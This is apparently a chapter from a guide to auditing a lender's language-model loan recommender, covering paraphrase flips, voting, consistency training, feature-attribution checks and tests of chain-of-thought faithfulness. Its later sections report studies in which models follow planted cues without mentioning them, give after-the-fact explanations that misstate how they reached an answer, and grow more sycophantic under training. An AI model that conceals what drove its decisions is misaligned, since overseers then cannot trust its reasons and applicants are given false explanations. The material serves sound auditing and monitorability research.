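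Even a confirmed cause explains only part of this refusal. The letter started at 0.55, so many other small edits could also have led to a refusal. If the lender removed the effect of "worked for", the next applicant at 0.55 might be refused because of some other phrase. The auditor should also ask why the application was so close to refusal, by changing facts such as the income or the loan size.

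Suppose the auditor investigates the lender's other repeatable flips in the same way and finds that about half involve how applicants describe their jobs. For the rest, no single edit makes a consistent difference, and the report should list them as unexplained instead of offering the most plausible explanation.

### Fixing the wording

The simplest repair is to use the same wording every time. The lender already gives the model the same instruction for every applicant, and it could look for a better one. But Sadrieh found in a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), that there is seldom one wording that works best for every case.

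Suppose two instructions judge the same 100 letters. Both are right on 83 and wrong on 5, the first alone is right on 7, and the second alone is right on 5. The first scores 90% and the second 88%, so the choice between them seems to matter little. Yet it decides the outcome for 12 applicants. Sadrieh measures this with

interaction = 1 − (gap between the best and worst wording overall) / (average gap within each case)

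which here is 1 − 2/12, or 83%. Across four small models and 11 tests, the average was 54%, ranging from 15% on a test where some wordings were bad for nearly everything to over 70% on others. Choosing the best instruction would leave the lender with a slightly smaller group of wrongly judged applicants, but many of them would be different people.

The lender can also replace the applicant's letter with a form, so that the wording of a letter can't affect the model. The model would then miss anything the form leaves out, such as the illness that explains a missed payment. If the lender instead used a model to fill in the form from the letter, rewording the letter could still change the entries, though an employee can check "still employed: yes" far more easily than "refuse". To fix the problem with job descriptions, the lender would only need to keep the letter and add one field for current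 employment.

### Asking several times and taking a vote

The lender could also have software paraphrase each letter four times, run all five versions and use the majority decision. This requires at least five times as many model calls, and it helps most when the wordings mostly agree. If 90% of all possible wordings of a letter lead to approval, two randomly chosen wordings disagree 18% of the time, but two independent five-version votes disagree only 1.7% of the time. If just 55% lead to approval, voting lowers the disagreement only from 49.5% to 48.3%, so it does almost nothing for the car letter.

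Voting doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, the majority answer across paraphrases was more accurate than the answer to the original question in only 8 of the 52 combinations of model and test, and less accurate in 39. Voting lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.5 percentage points but raised Llama 3.1 8B's by 3.8. The comparison slightly favors the original questions, because they come from published tests and are probably clearer than most paraphrases. The researchers also report that models can recover some lost correct answers by paraphrasing the question themselves.

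In the lender's test of 40 applications, a vote across the wordings would have been right on 37, compared with 36 for the original letters. The split votes are more useful than the one extra correct answer. If the lender sent every application with a split vote to a loan officer, loan officers would decide 13 applications and the model would decide 27. The model would be right on 26 of those, and wrong on the one that got the same wrong answer in every wording.

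### Training the model to be consistent

The repairs described so far do not change the model, so the inconsistency returns when the lender stops using them. Training could in principle remove it. Choi retrained three small models to restate each question, paraphrase it and check that the paraphrase led to the same answer. The table gives the results on new questions. "Spread" is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three wordings of a question, averaged over all questions. Choi reports it as a logarithmic score, which is converted here into percentage points.

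| Model | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | General knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Maths | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | General knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
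| Qwen3 4B | Maths | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Four of the six rows improved on both measures. In maths, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but less consistent. Llama's gains are probably overstated. Choi chose the questions because this Llama model answered them inconsistently, so almost any change to the model, even a pointless one, could have made it look more consistent on them.

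Sadrieh studied how a model's parameters change when it trains on several wordings of the same example at once. Each wording pushes every parameter slightly up or down. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and ordinary averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total push. Sadrieh's method discards the smallest pushes, picks the direction with the larger total push, and averages only the pushes in that direction. If three wordings push a parameter by +3, +2 and −1, ordinary training uses the average of 1.33, while this method uses 2.5.

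On the two smallest models, with about a billion parameters or fewer, this roughly halved the variation between wordings of the same example, though one of them lost some accuracy. The advantage disappeared on two 8B models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters to save computing power. Simply mixing many wordings into the training data gave the best accuracy on three of the four models but did not reliably reduce the variation.

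Another method penalizes the model during training when two wordings produce different output probabilities. It gave the best results on Llama 3.1 8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single wording. Sadrieh attributes this to a failure to carry over to new kinds of task. A lender that buys a model "trained for consistency" therefore can't assume the training covered anything like loan letters.

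The training does not take much computing. Sadrieh's runs with several wordings took six to ten hours on one to four high-end processors. But the lender needs access to the model's parameters, which it may not have, and retraining produces a different model from the one the auditor tested.

The lender should start by adding the extra field to the form, because this takes little work and addresses a cause that the auditor has confirmed. The next best option is to send split votes to a person, which takes more staff time but also covers flips that nobody can explain. Training makes sense only if those two repairs leave too many flips.

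### Consistent and wrong

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models directly for consistency between related answers. They also warn that a model can satisfy a consistency measure in useless ways, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They therefore want developers to combine the two goals and maximise

accuracy on individual answers + λ × consistency between answers

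where λ sets how much consistency counts. If λ is too high, the model may give up correct answers to gain agreement.

This could easily happen to the lender. Suppose 9 of the 13 applicants with conflicting recommendations deserved approval, and retraining teaches the model to refuse all 13. The flip rate falls to zero, so an auditor who checked only that rate would report a perfect repair. But the model now wrongly refuses those 9 applicants and still gets one other application wrong, so its accuracy drops from 90% to 75%.

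Real training can do this on a small scale. Sadrieh examined the six examples on which one model's answers had varied most between wordings. After the new training, the model gave the same answer under every wording on four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong. Consistency training may also strengthen an existing fault. Pres and colleagues cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which it amplified *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, in models built to study such faults. If the lender's model already favoured confident applicants, this training might make it favour them more consistently.

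### Testing again from the beginning

After any repair, the auditor has to repeat all the tests, not just the one that failed. Accuracy may have fallen, as with Llama in maths. The model may have stopped responding to facts, so the auditor has to rerun the letters with raised debts. The noise floor and the reasons the model gives for its refusals may also have changed. Even adding the new field to the form requires a full retest, because it adds tokens to every application, including those that never flipped.

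The retest also needs new letters. The auditor investigated the old letters because they flipped, and the lender designed the repair around them. Good results on those letters would show only that the repair works where the lender already knew about the problem. The old letters are still worth running separately to check that the known faults are gone.

Suppose the lender adds the employment field, and the auditor tests the model on 400 new applications. Accuracy stays at 90%, and the excess of flips over the noise floor drops from 12.5 to 5 percentage points. The repair helped, but the excess is still above the 2-point limit, so the lender fails again.

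A lender whose model fails the audit may want to try again. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a model that should fail, a lender that submits ten equally bad models, each tested on new letters, has about a 40% chance of getting at least one pass. The auditor and the lender should agree in advance on the number of attempts and make each test stricter to match. With ten attempts, limiting the chance of a wrong pass to 0.5% per test keeps the overall chance below 5%. The audit report should also list the failed attempts, since a pass on the tenth try is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

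## Checking explanations that score parts of the input

Suppose the lender's vendor now offers a tool that highlights the words in each letter that supposedly led to the recommendation. Highlighting of this kind is a *feature attribution*, an explanation that gives each part of the input a score for its share in the output. Reliable scores would speed up the search for the remaining flips and support the lender's third claim, that the reasons it names for refusals are the real ones. But a highlighted letter looks convincing whether or not the scores are right, so the auditor has to test the tool as well as the model. (All figures for the lender remain illustrative.)

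### Where the scores come from

LIME makes many altered copies of an application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. In the notation of Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the real model, x′ runs over the altered copies, π(x′) gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weights in g are the scores. They describe the model's behavior only near one application, and only as accurately as a weighted sum can approximate it.

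SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. The share of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where n is the number of features, S runs over every group of features that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the group, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S have their real values. This amounts to adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each contributes when it joins.

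Suppose the loan model's probability of approval is 0 with neither income nor payment history, 0.4 with income alone, 0.2 with history alone, and 0.8 with both. Income adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.5. History adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its share is 0.3. The shares add up to 0.8, the probability with both.

But a model can't leave income blank, so "without income" means that a stand-in value, the *baseline*, replaces the real one. Suppose the stand-ins above were a very low income and a bad payment history, and the auditor now uses the average applicant's values instead. The model gives 0.4 with both stand-ins, 0.5 with the real income alone, 0.6 with the real history alone, and still 0.8 with both real values. Income's share falls to 0.15 and history's to 0.25. History is now the main reason, although the model and the applicant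 haven't changed. Both answers are correct, but one compares the applicant with someone who has a very low income and a bad payment history, and the other with the average applicant, so an explanation that gives a main reason must also state the baseline.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ combinations of n features, so software samples some of them. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) applied SHAP to three small language models that judged real loan records with 21 features. This took about 440 model calls per loan. With the same settings, a 150-word letter would take about 3,000 calls if every word were a feature. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) notes that many attribution methods assume tables with clearly defined features. The lender's auditor would therefore do better to score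 whole facts, such as the applicant's job or debts, than single words.

Gradient methods, which need white-box access, score each input number by how fast the output changes with it. Suppose the approval score rises by 0.01 for every $1,000 of income up to $50,000 and then stays flat. For someone who earns $60,000, the gradient is zero even though income raised the score. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the real input, then multiplying by the input's change from the baseline. Starting from zero income, it gives income a score of 0.5. With text, the path runs through the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and most points on it don't correspond to any word.

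### Randomising the model

A model's explanations should change when the model is badly damaged. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the trained parameters of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputing the saliency maps at each stage. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which had no real relationship to the images.

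Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, produced nearly the same pictures even after the whole network was randomised. Those pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the correlation between the old and new scores, taking their signs into account, fell to zero almost immediately. Anyone judging by eye would have missed this change, because the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation.

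*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that a method can fail this check on one task and pass it on another. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version in which only one of several objects in the picture determined the label. Passing shows that the scores depend on the model, but not that they describe it correctly.

The lender's auditor has only black-box access, so they can't randomise the parameters themselves. They could ask the vendor to do it, or connect the highlighting tool to a dummy program that approves letters at random. If the tool still highlights "missed a payment" in letter after letter, it is picking out words that sound financial.

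### Deleting the highlighted parts

Next, the auditor removes the parts with the highest scores and checks whether the output changes more than it does after removing random parts of the same length. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports this test on a small language model that answered 120 factual questions. Deleting tokens in the order given by Integrated Gradients worked better than random orders for 91% of the output tokens, and adding them back in that order did so for 78%. So the scores contained information about the model.

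The test also has weaknesses. A letter with parts removed is unlike the text the model learned from, so the output may change because of the gap rather than the missing fact. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to LIME-style methods generally. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), some attribution methods look better only because the test left more of the input in place. Removing an important sentence may also barely change the output. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), the effect was limited for every method tested, because language models can fill gaps from memory. A loan model has no memory of the applicant, but it could still infer a steady income from a remark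 about a mortgage.

Replacing a fact avoids most of these problems. The auditor can change "I've never missed a payment" to "I missed two payments last year", and the result is still a letter somebody might send.

### Changing the settings

The auditor then reruns the tool with a different baseline, a different random sample and a different definition of the output. Nguyen found that the definition of the output matters a great deal. Explaining the next token's raw score, its probability or the logarithm of its probability gave three different rankings of the prompt's tokens, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. On average, any two rankings shared only 43% to 60% of their top five tokens.

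Unlike older classifiers, a language model adds each word it writes to the input for the next one, so its own words can also receive scores. In Nguyen's test, 29% of the total score went to words the model had just written and 25% to the user's question. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. If the lender's model writes a few sentences before it recommends refusal, the tool may give most of the credit to the model's own phrase "high debts". That score correctly identifies what predicted the word "refuse", but it doesn't show which part of the applicant's letter led the model to refusal. Nguyen calls this confusion the *self-attribution fallacy*. When he held the model's own words fixed and scored only the prompt, almost half of the top five prompt tokens changed.

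Newer methods try to trace influence through the generated words back to the prompt. The method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) beat simpler scoring in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, by 11% on average. But the comparisons were perturbation tests, so they share some of the weaknesses of deletion. *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that the Shapley value can't be applied directly to language models. An auditor should ask which version of the calculation a vendor uses and which words can receive a score.

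Retraining a model can change its explanations, just as changing the settings can. If income and savings rise and fall together, two equally accurate versions of a model may rely on different ones. If the vendor's retraining replaces one version with the other, a ranking of income and savings has to change to stay faithful to the model. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated in this way. The lender should therefore expect its "main reasons" to change after some updates even if its decisions do not.

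### Comparing methods

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution tools at work. Of these, 21 said they often found that methods disagreed about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For a news classifier, they took each method's 11 highest-scoring words, about a quarter of a typical text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words appeared at the same rank in both lists. The methods disagreed less on tables with few features, and LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both scored large patches. The news classifier was an older type of model than today's language models,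 but longer inputs and more complicated models give no reason to expect better agreement.

Some disagreement is harmless because the methods measure contributions against different baselines, as with the shares of 0.5 and 0.15 for the same income, so the auditor has to match the settings before comparing results. Some disagreement comes from biases in the methods themselves. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested methods on inputs that included meaningless sequences of full stops and commas, and argues that they can favour particular tokens or positions regardless of the content.

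Agreement between methods is also weak evidence, especially when the methods are similar. On tabular data, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, consistently agreed with the plain gradient, as expected. On images, where the gradient methods scored single pixels, they mostly disagreed with one another. When Krishna and colleagues asked people how they resolved disagreements, 86% of the answers amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing. An auditor can do better by editing the disputed fact in the input and checking how the model responds.

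### Rewording the letter

The last check combines attribution with the paraphrase test. Suppose an applicant's letter gets a probability of approval of 0.98 in two wordings, so there is no flip, but the tool produces these scores:

| Fact | Score, original wording | Score, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Six years in the same job | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| No missed payments | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Income | 0.20 | 0.20 |

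The auditor first runs the tool several times on the original letter, because sampling makes explanations vary between runs too. If the scores vary by only 0.03, the change between wordings is real. The auditor then edits the job in both wordings, for instance to "I started last month". If this lowers the probability much more in the original than in the paraphrase, the model relies on different facts depending on the wording, a fault the flip rate would not reveal. If the edit has the same effect in both, the scores changed even though the model treats the job the same way, and the lender shouldn't quote them to an applicant.

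There is little published evidence on how often this happens. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) recomputed SHAP scores after replacing words in film reviews with synonyms. Their measure averages the similarity between explanations of *different* reviews with the same label, so it can't show whether rewording a review changed its explanation. Their models were also small BERT-type models.

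### The same score for opposite behaviour

Even a correctly calculated score may not show whether earning more would help an applicant. Suppose only income differs from the baseline. The probability of approval is 0.3 at the baseline income of $20,000 and 0.8 at the applicant's $60,000, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give income a score of 0.5. Two models can match at those incomes but differ above $60,000. In one, the probability keeps rising, to 0.85 at $65,000. In the other, it is already falling at $60,000 and drops to 0.75 at $65,000. Earning $5,000 more would therefore help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second, although income scores 0.5 in both.

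*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output at the baseline. A method is *linear* if, when a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which are usually presented as strengths.

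The proof needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about, as $20,000 does if the question concerns incomes from $55,000 to $65,000. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it, which ordinary neural networks can do. Then, for any rule that uses only the scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has,

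specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rate at which the rule is guaranteed to detect the second behaviour, and specificity is the rate at which it is guaranteed to recognise the first. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which is enough to reach this limit.

The proof covers the worst case, and training may rarely produce the awkward models it relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were no better than chance on images.

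It's unclear how far this result applies to language models. The theorem is stated for continuous inputs, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to discrete inputs with enough values. Nguyen found that Integrated Gradients isn't complete on a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its parts. The sum of the scores missed the true change in output by a median of 47% to 121%, depending on how finely he divided the path. The theorem doesn't cover a method that misses by that much, so it doesn't prove that Integrated Gradients can fail on this model, but that doesn't show that the method is reliable there.

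Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly, many times. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and an auditor wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%. By their formula, n random queries detect such an effect with probability 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 92% for five queries. Checking ten features together takes about 20,000 queries. Direct testing therefore takes few queries when somebody has specified the fact to be tested and many when nobody knows where to look. The lender's third claim needs few because it concerns a single fact given in the model's output.

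### What the scores are still good for

Auditors can reasonably use attribution to decide where to look, because a lead can be useful without being right every time. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that decided purely by race or, for a set of German loan applicants, purely by gender, and LIME and SHAP both revealed this. If the vendor's tool gives a high score to an applicant's name or postcode, the auditor can replace it with another, rerun the model on the changed letter, and may find a serious fault within minutes.

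A low score doesn't clear a model in the same way. Slack and colleagues also disguised their classifiers. On the German data, LIME ranked a harmless feature first for 91% of applicants, and SHAP ranked a feature other than gender first for 85%. Comparing the decisions for real men and women would still have revealed the bias, so the auditor should make that comparison whatever the tool shows.

Lenders also use the scores to give applicants the reasons for a refusal, since US law requires them to give reasons. According to *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026), financial institutions commonly adopt SHAP and LIME to make their models less opaque, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes the practice as close to a default in credit risk. For a conventional model with 20 features, this is defensible if the lender compares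 every applicant with the same baseline, such as the average approved applicant, and checks each stated reason by changing that input and rerunning the model. A lender that skips this check is telling applicants what to change based on scores that may not predict the effect of the change.

### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. As Slack and colleagues summarise the case, explanations produced after the fact are not necessarily faithful to the model, and they show correlations rather than the original computation.

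Suppose the lender used a scorecard that gave 3 points for no missed payments, 2 for debts below 40% of income and 1 for three years in the same job, and approved applicants with at least 4 points. An applicant with high debts and a new job but no missed payments would get 3 points and be refused. Either lowering the debts below 40% of income or staying in the job for three years would be enough for approval. Anyone with the scorecard can work this out without choosing a baseline or drawing a sample.

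Reading a scorecard can also reveal things that ordinary testing misses. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) construct two models that differ only in the weight on an input that is zero in every test case. The models have identical accuracy and confidence on the test but behave differently when that input is nonzero in use. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that an auditor needs access to the model's structure. But their theorem covers only measurements on the sampled cases, so an auditor who thought to add cases with that input would also notice the difference. A scorecard shows the input's weight on its own line, so a reader can see the difference without having to think of that test.

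The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports that *boosted trees*, which add up the results of many small decision trees, beat simple credit models by more than lenders are willing to give up. The loss in accuracy varies with the data, so the lender should measure it. Suppose a scorecard is right on 88% of the 400 test applications and the language model on 90%. If they disagree on 40 applications, with the language model right on 24 and the scorecard on 16, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 27% of the time if the two were equally accurate, so the lender would have no good evidence that the scorecard is worse.

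People also disagree about which models count as readable. AlMarri and colleagues use boosted trees as their "transparent and interpretable baseline", though their settings allowed up to 10,000 trees with 63 end points each. A readable model also doesn't guarantee good oversight. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. A scorecard can also discriminate through an innocent-looking item that is correlated with race.

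Rudin's remedy doesn't work for the letters themselves, since a scorecard can't interpret "my hours may be cut". Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, are trying to build a language model that people can at least partly interpret. Their Steerling-8B passes its internal results through a layer of labelled concepts just before the output, so the score for each possible word is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. It was also trained throughout on text with words masked out, so inputs with missing words resemble its training data. On standard tests it came within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

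That gap is small, although Guide Labs sells this approach and part of the gap may come from the smaller amount of training. The labels are a bigger weakness. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, which would make its name misleading even though its contribution is calculated exactly. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and don't claim that the whole model is understandable.

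The lender can get much of the benefit without a new kind of language model. Its present model would only have to fill in a form from each letter, as in the repair considered earlier, and a scorecard could make the recommendation from the checked entries. The auditor would then run the paraphrase test on the entries instead of the recommendation. Every refusal would come with a reason that anyone could verify by adding up the points.

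## Checking the reasons a model writes out

Unlike a scorecard, the lender's present model gives its reasons in sentences, such as "Debts are high relative to income, so I recommend refusal," and an auditor can't tell by reading them whether debts had anything to do with it. In published experiments, models have often left out something that demonstrably changed their answer. How often they do so depends heavily on the model, the thing left out and the person or program judging the text. (All figures for the lender remain illustrative.)

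### Reasons before and after the decision

The auditor may receive two kinds of text. The first is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a language model writes before or alongside its answer. The lender's model writes a few sentences about each letter before "approve" or "refuse", and those sentences can influence its recommendation. The second is a justification requested afterwards, which comes too late to influence the recommendation. If an employee types "Why did you refuse this application?" the next day, the model receives the letter, its earlier text and the question, and writes whatever its training makes likely to come next.

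In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a faithful chain of thought to contain steps that matter to the answer and to include every critical cause, though not every internal computation. A model can break these rules and still be right. In their example, a model working out the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 writes that the third side is 16, then adds 13 instead and gets the correct total of 30. Adding 16 would have given 33, so the 13 came from a computation that the model never wrote down.

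Justifications that a model gives after answering can be even less accurate. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table for sums of "something near 36" and "something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. People explain addition this way, and the training text presumably contains thousands of such explanations.

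Nothing in ordinary training requires an accurate account of causes, and high debts sound sensible as a reason for almost any refusal.

### Planting a cue

The auditor seldom knows the true cause of a decision, so there is nothing to compare the stated reason with. The standard test gets around this by supplying a cause:

1. Run a set of questions and record the answers.
2. Add a cue that pushes towards a different answer and should carry no weight. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which asked a model to judge people's behaviour in real disputes, the cue began, "An expert thinks the author is not in the wrong".
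3. Keep the cases in which the answer moves to the one the cue suggests.
4. Have a person or another model read the reasons in those cases and decide whether they mention the cue.
5. Divide the number of mentions by the number of cases kept.

The lender's auditor takes 300 applications that the model approves and adds a line to each file: "A colleague at the branch thinks we should refuse this one." The lending policy gives such opinions no weight. With the line added, the model refuses 60 of the 300. The written reasons mention the colleague in 21 of those refusals (35%). In the other 39, they cite debts, short employment or irregular income.

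Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, combine the two rates in a simple formula:

unmentioned influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that acknowledge it)

For the lender this is 0.20 × 0.65 = 13% of all the files with a note. Some of these refusals would have happened anyway. Suppose the auditor reruns the 300 files without the note and the model refuses 9 of them, or 3%. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, subtract such a baseline, which here leaves 10%. The 35% also needs correcting, because a model that doesn't mention the note is not being unfaithful if the note had no effect. If 9 of the 39 silent refusals would have happened anyway, the model acknowledged the note in 21 of the remaining 51 cases, or 41%. Guan, Wang and colleagues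 (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, have released a filter that makes such tests less sensitive to cases dominated by noise.

A planted cue can show that a true reason leaves out something that changed the decision. Testing the lender's third claim, that changing the fact named as decisive usually turns a refusal into an approval, would not show this. Suppose an applicant has a 0.60 probability of approval without the note and 0.40 with it. The model refuses the application and gives debts as the reason. When the auditor lowers the debts, the probability rises to 0.65, so the stated reason passes the test. But deleting the note would also have produced an approval, and the applicant is never told about it.

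### What models leave out

The test comes from Turpin and colleagues (2023), whose work Barez and colleagues summarise. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by solved examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models often chose B for the new question as well, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their explanations, and when B was wrong, they wrote detailed arguments for it.

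In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of cue to test *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in about 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the cue, tended to be longer than the faithful ones. When further training led models to exploit cues more often, the models still mentioned the cues less than 2% of the time.

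Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the same six kinds of cue to 12 open-weight models. The rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Using keyword searches, Young also found acknowledgements of the cue in the thinking text in about 87.5% of cases, but in the final answer text in only about 28.6%. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A more ordinary explanation is that the final text is short and leaves out most of what came before. Either way, an employee of the lender who sees only the final explanation is reading the less informative text, so the auditor should ask the vendor for the thinking text as well.

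These percentages are less reliable than they look, because someone has to decide what counts as acknowledging a cue. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three automatic methods for deciding this. Young reports that the methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For cues that invite flattery of the user, two of them agreed hardly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.06). If one vendor advertises 70% and another 60%, the difference may come entirely from the grading method.

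Newer commercial models still have this problem. Dhoot and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 60 hard science questions that each model could usually answer. They hid a wrong answer in the formatting around each question, and all 11 models chose it more often than chance. After subtracting the baseline, gpt-oss-120b followed the hidden answer without mentioning it on 3% of questions and GPT-5.5 on 38%. How often a model followed such cues did not predict how often it left them unmentioned. Gemini 3 Flash followed them most often but ranked near the middle for not mentioning them, while GPT-5.5 ranked highest for not mentioning them but followed them only moderately often.

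Whether a model acknowledges a cue in its reasoning also depends on where the cue appears. Gema and colleagues gave 15 open-weight models the same information about a person's preferences, either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool that had fetched it from emails or notes. They counted an acknowledgement only if the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. Every model acknowledged the preferences more often when they were in the message, by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Every model also did so more often when a summary stated the preference outright than when the model had to infer it from the raw emails. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between message and tool. A second grader found higher rates of acknowledgement for every model, but the main comparisons held.

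Loan files contain a lot of fetched material, such as bank statements and emails from brokers, so the auditor should plant the colleague's opinion in an attached email as well as in the main text. The auditor should expect a lower rate for the email.

### Reasons and close decisions

The reasons may be least reliable for the applicants whose recommendations flip. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that a model's reasoning was less faithful to its answer when the model was less certain of that answer. The correlation between certainty and faithfulness was positive for every model and set of questions, ranging from 0.33 to 0.80. Faithfulness had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was right. The car letter, at 0.55, is the kind of uncertain case in which the written reasons may not be faithful.

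*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined pairs of runs in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question. Except in GPT-4o, whose reasoning changed along with its answer, the step-by-step reasoning stayed highly similar and only the closing statement of the deciding factor changed. An auditor can check for this pattern without running more tests by reading the model's reasons for both versions of each flipped letter. If both texts list six years of steady employment and moderately high debts, but one ends in approval and the other in refusal, the listed facts don't explain the difference.

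### Silence is not always concealment

A planted cue is a narrow case because it points to one answer and is usually something a careful reader would notice. Results for one kind of cue may not carry over to another. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So a model that always mentions the colleague's note might never mention that an applicant's spelling affected the result.

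An omission also doesn't prove that a model is hiding something. A loan officer who glances at a colleague's note and then writes "debts too high" may not have noticed that the note affected the decision, or may think its effect is too obvious to mention. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness, but still regard any notable amount as dangerous.

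Sometimes a model's written reasons name the cause of its decision without quoting the phrase that led to it. The model may have refused the tidied car letter because it treated "worked for" as weaker evidence than "been with" that the applicant still had the job. If so, "It is unclear whether the applicant is still employed there" would be a faithful reason, but a grader searching for "worked for" would mark it as an omission. The grader's instructions have to allow for paraphrase.

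### When the reasoning does the work

The best argument for relying on written reasoning is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without it. Emmons and colleagues, testing Google's Gemini models in 2025, distinguished reasoning that justifies an answer the model could already give from reasoning the model needs to reach an answer. In the second case, the model has to write out its working because it has nowhere else to do it.

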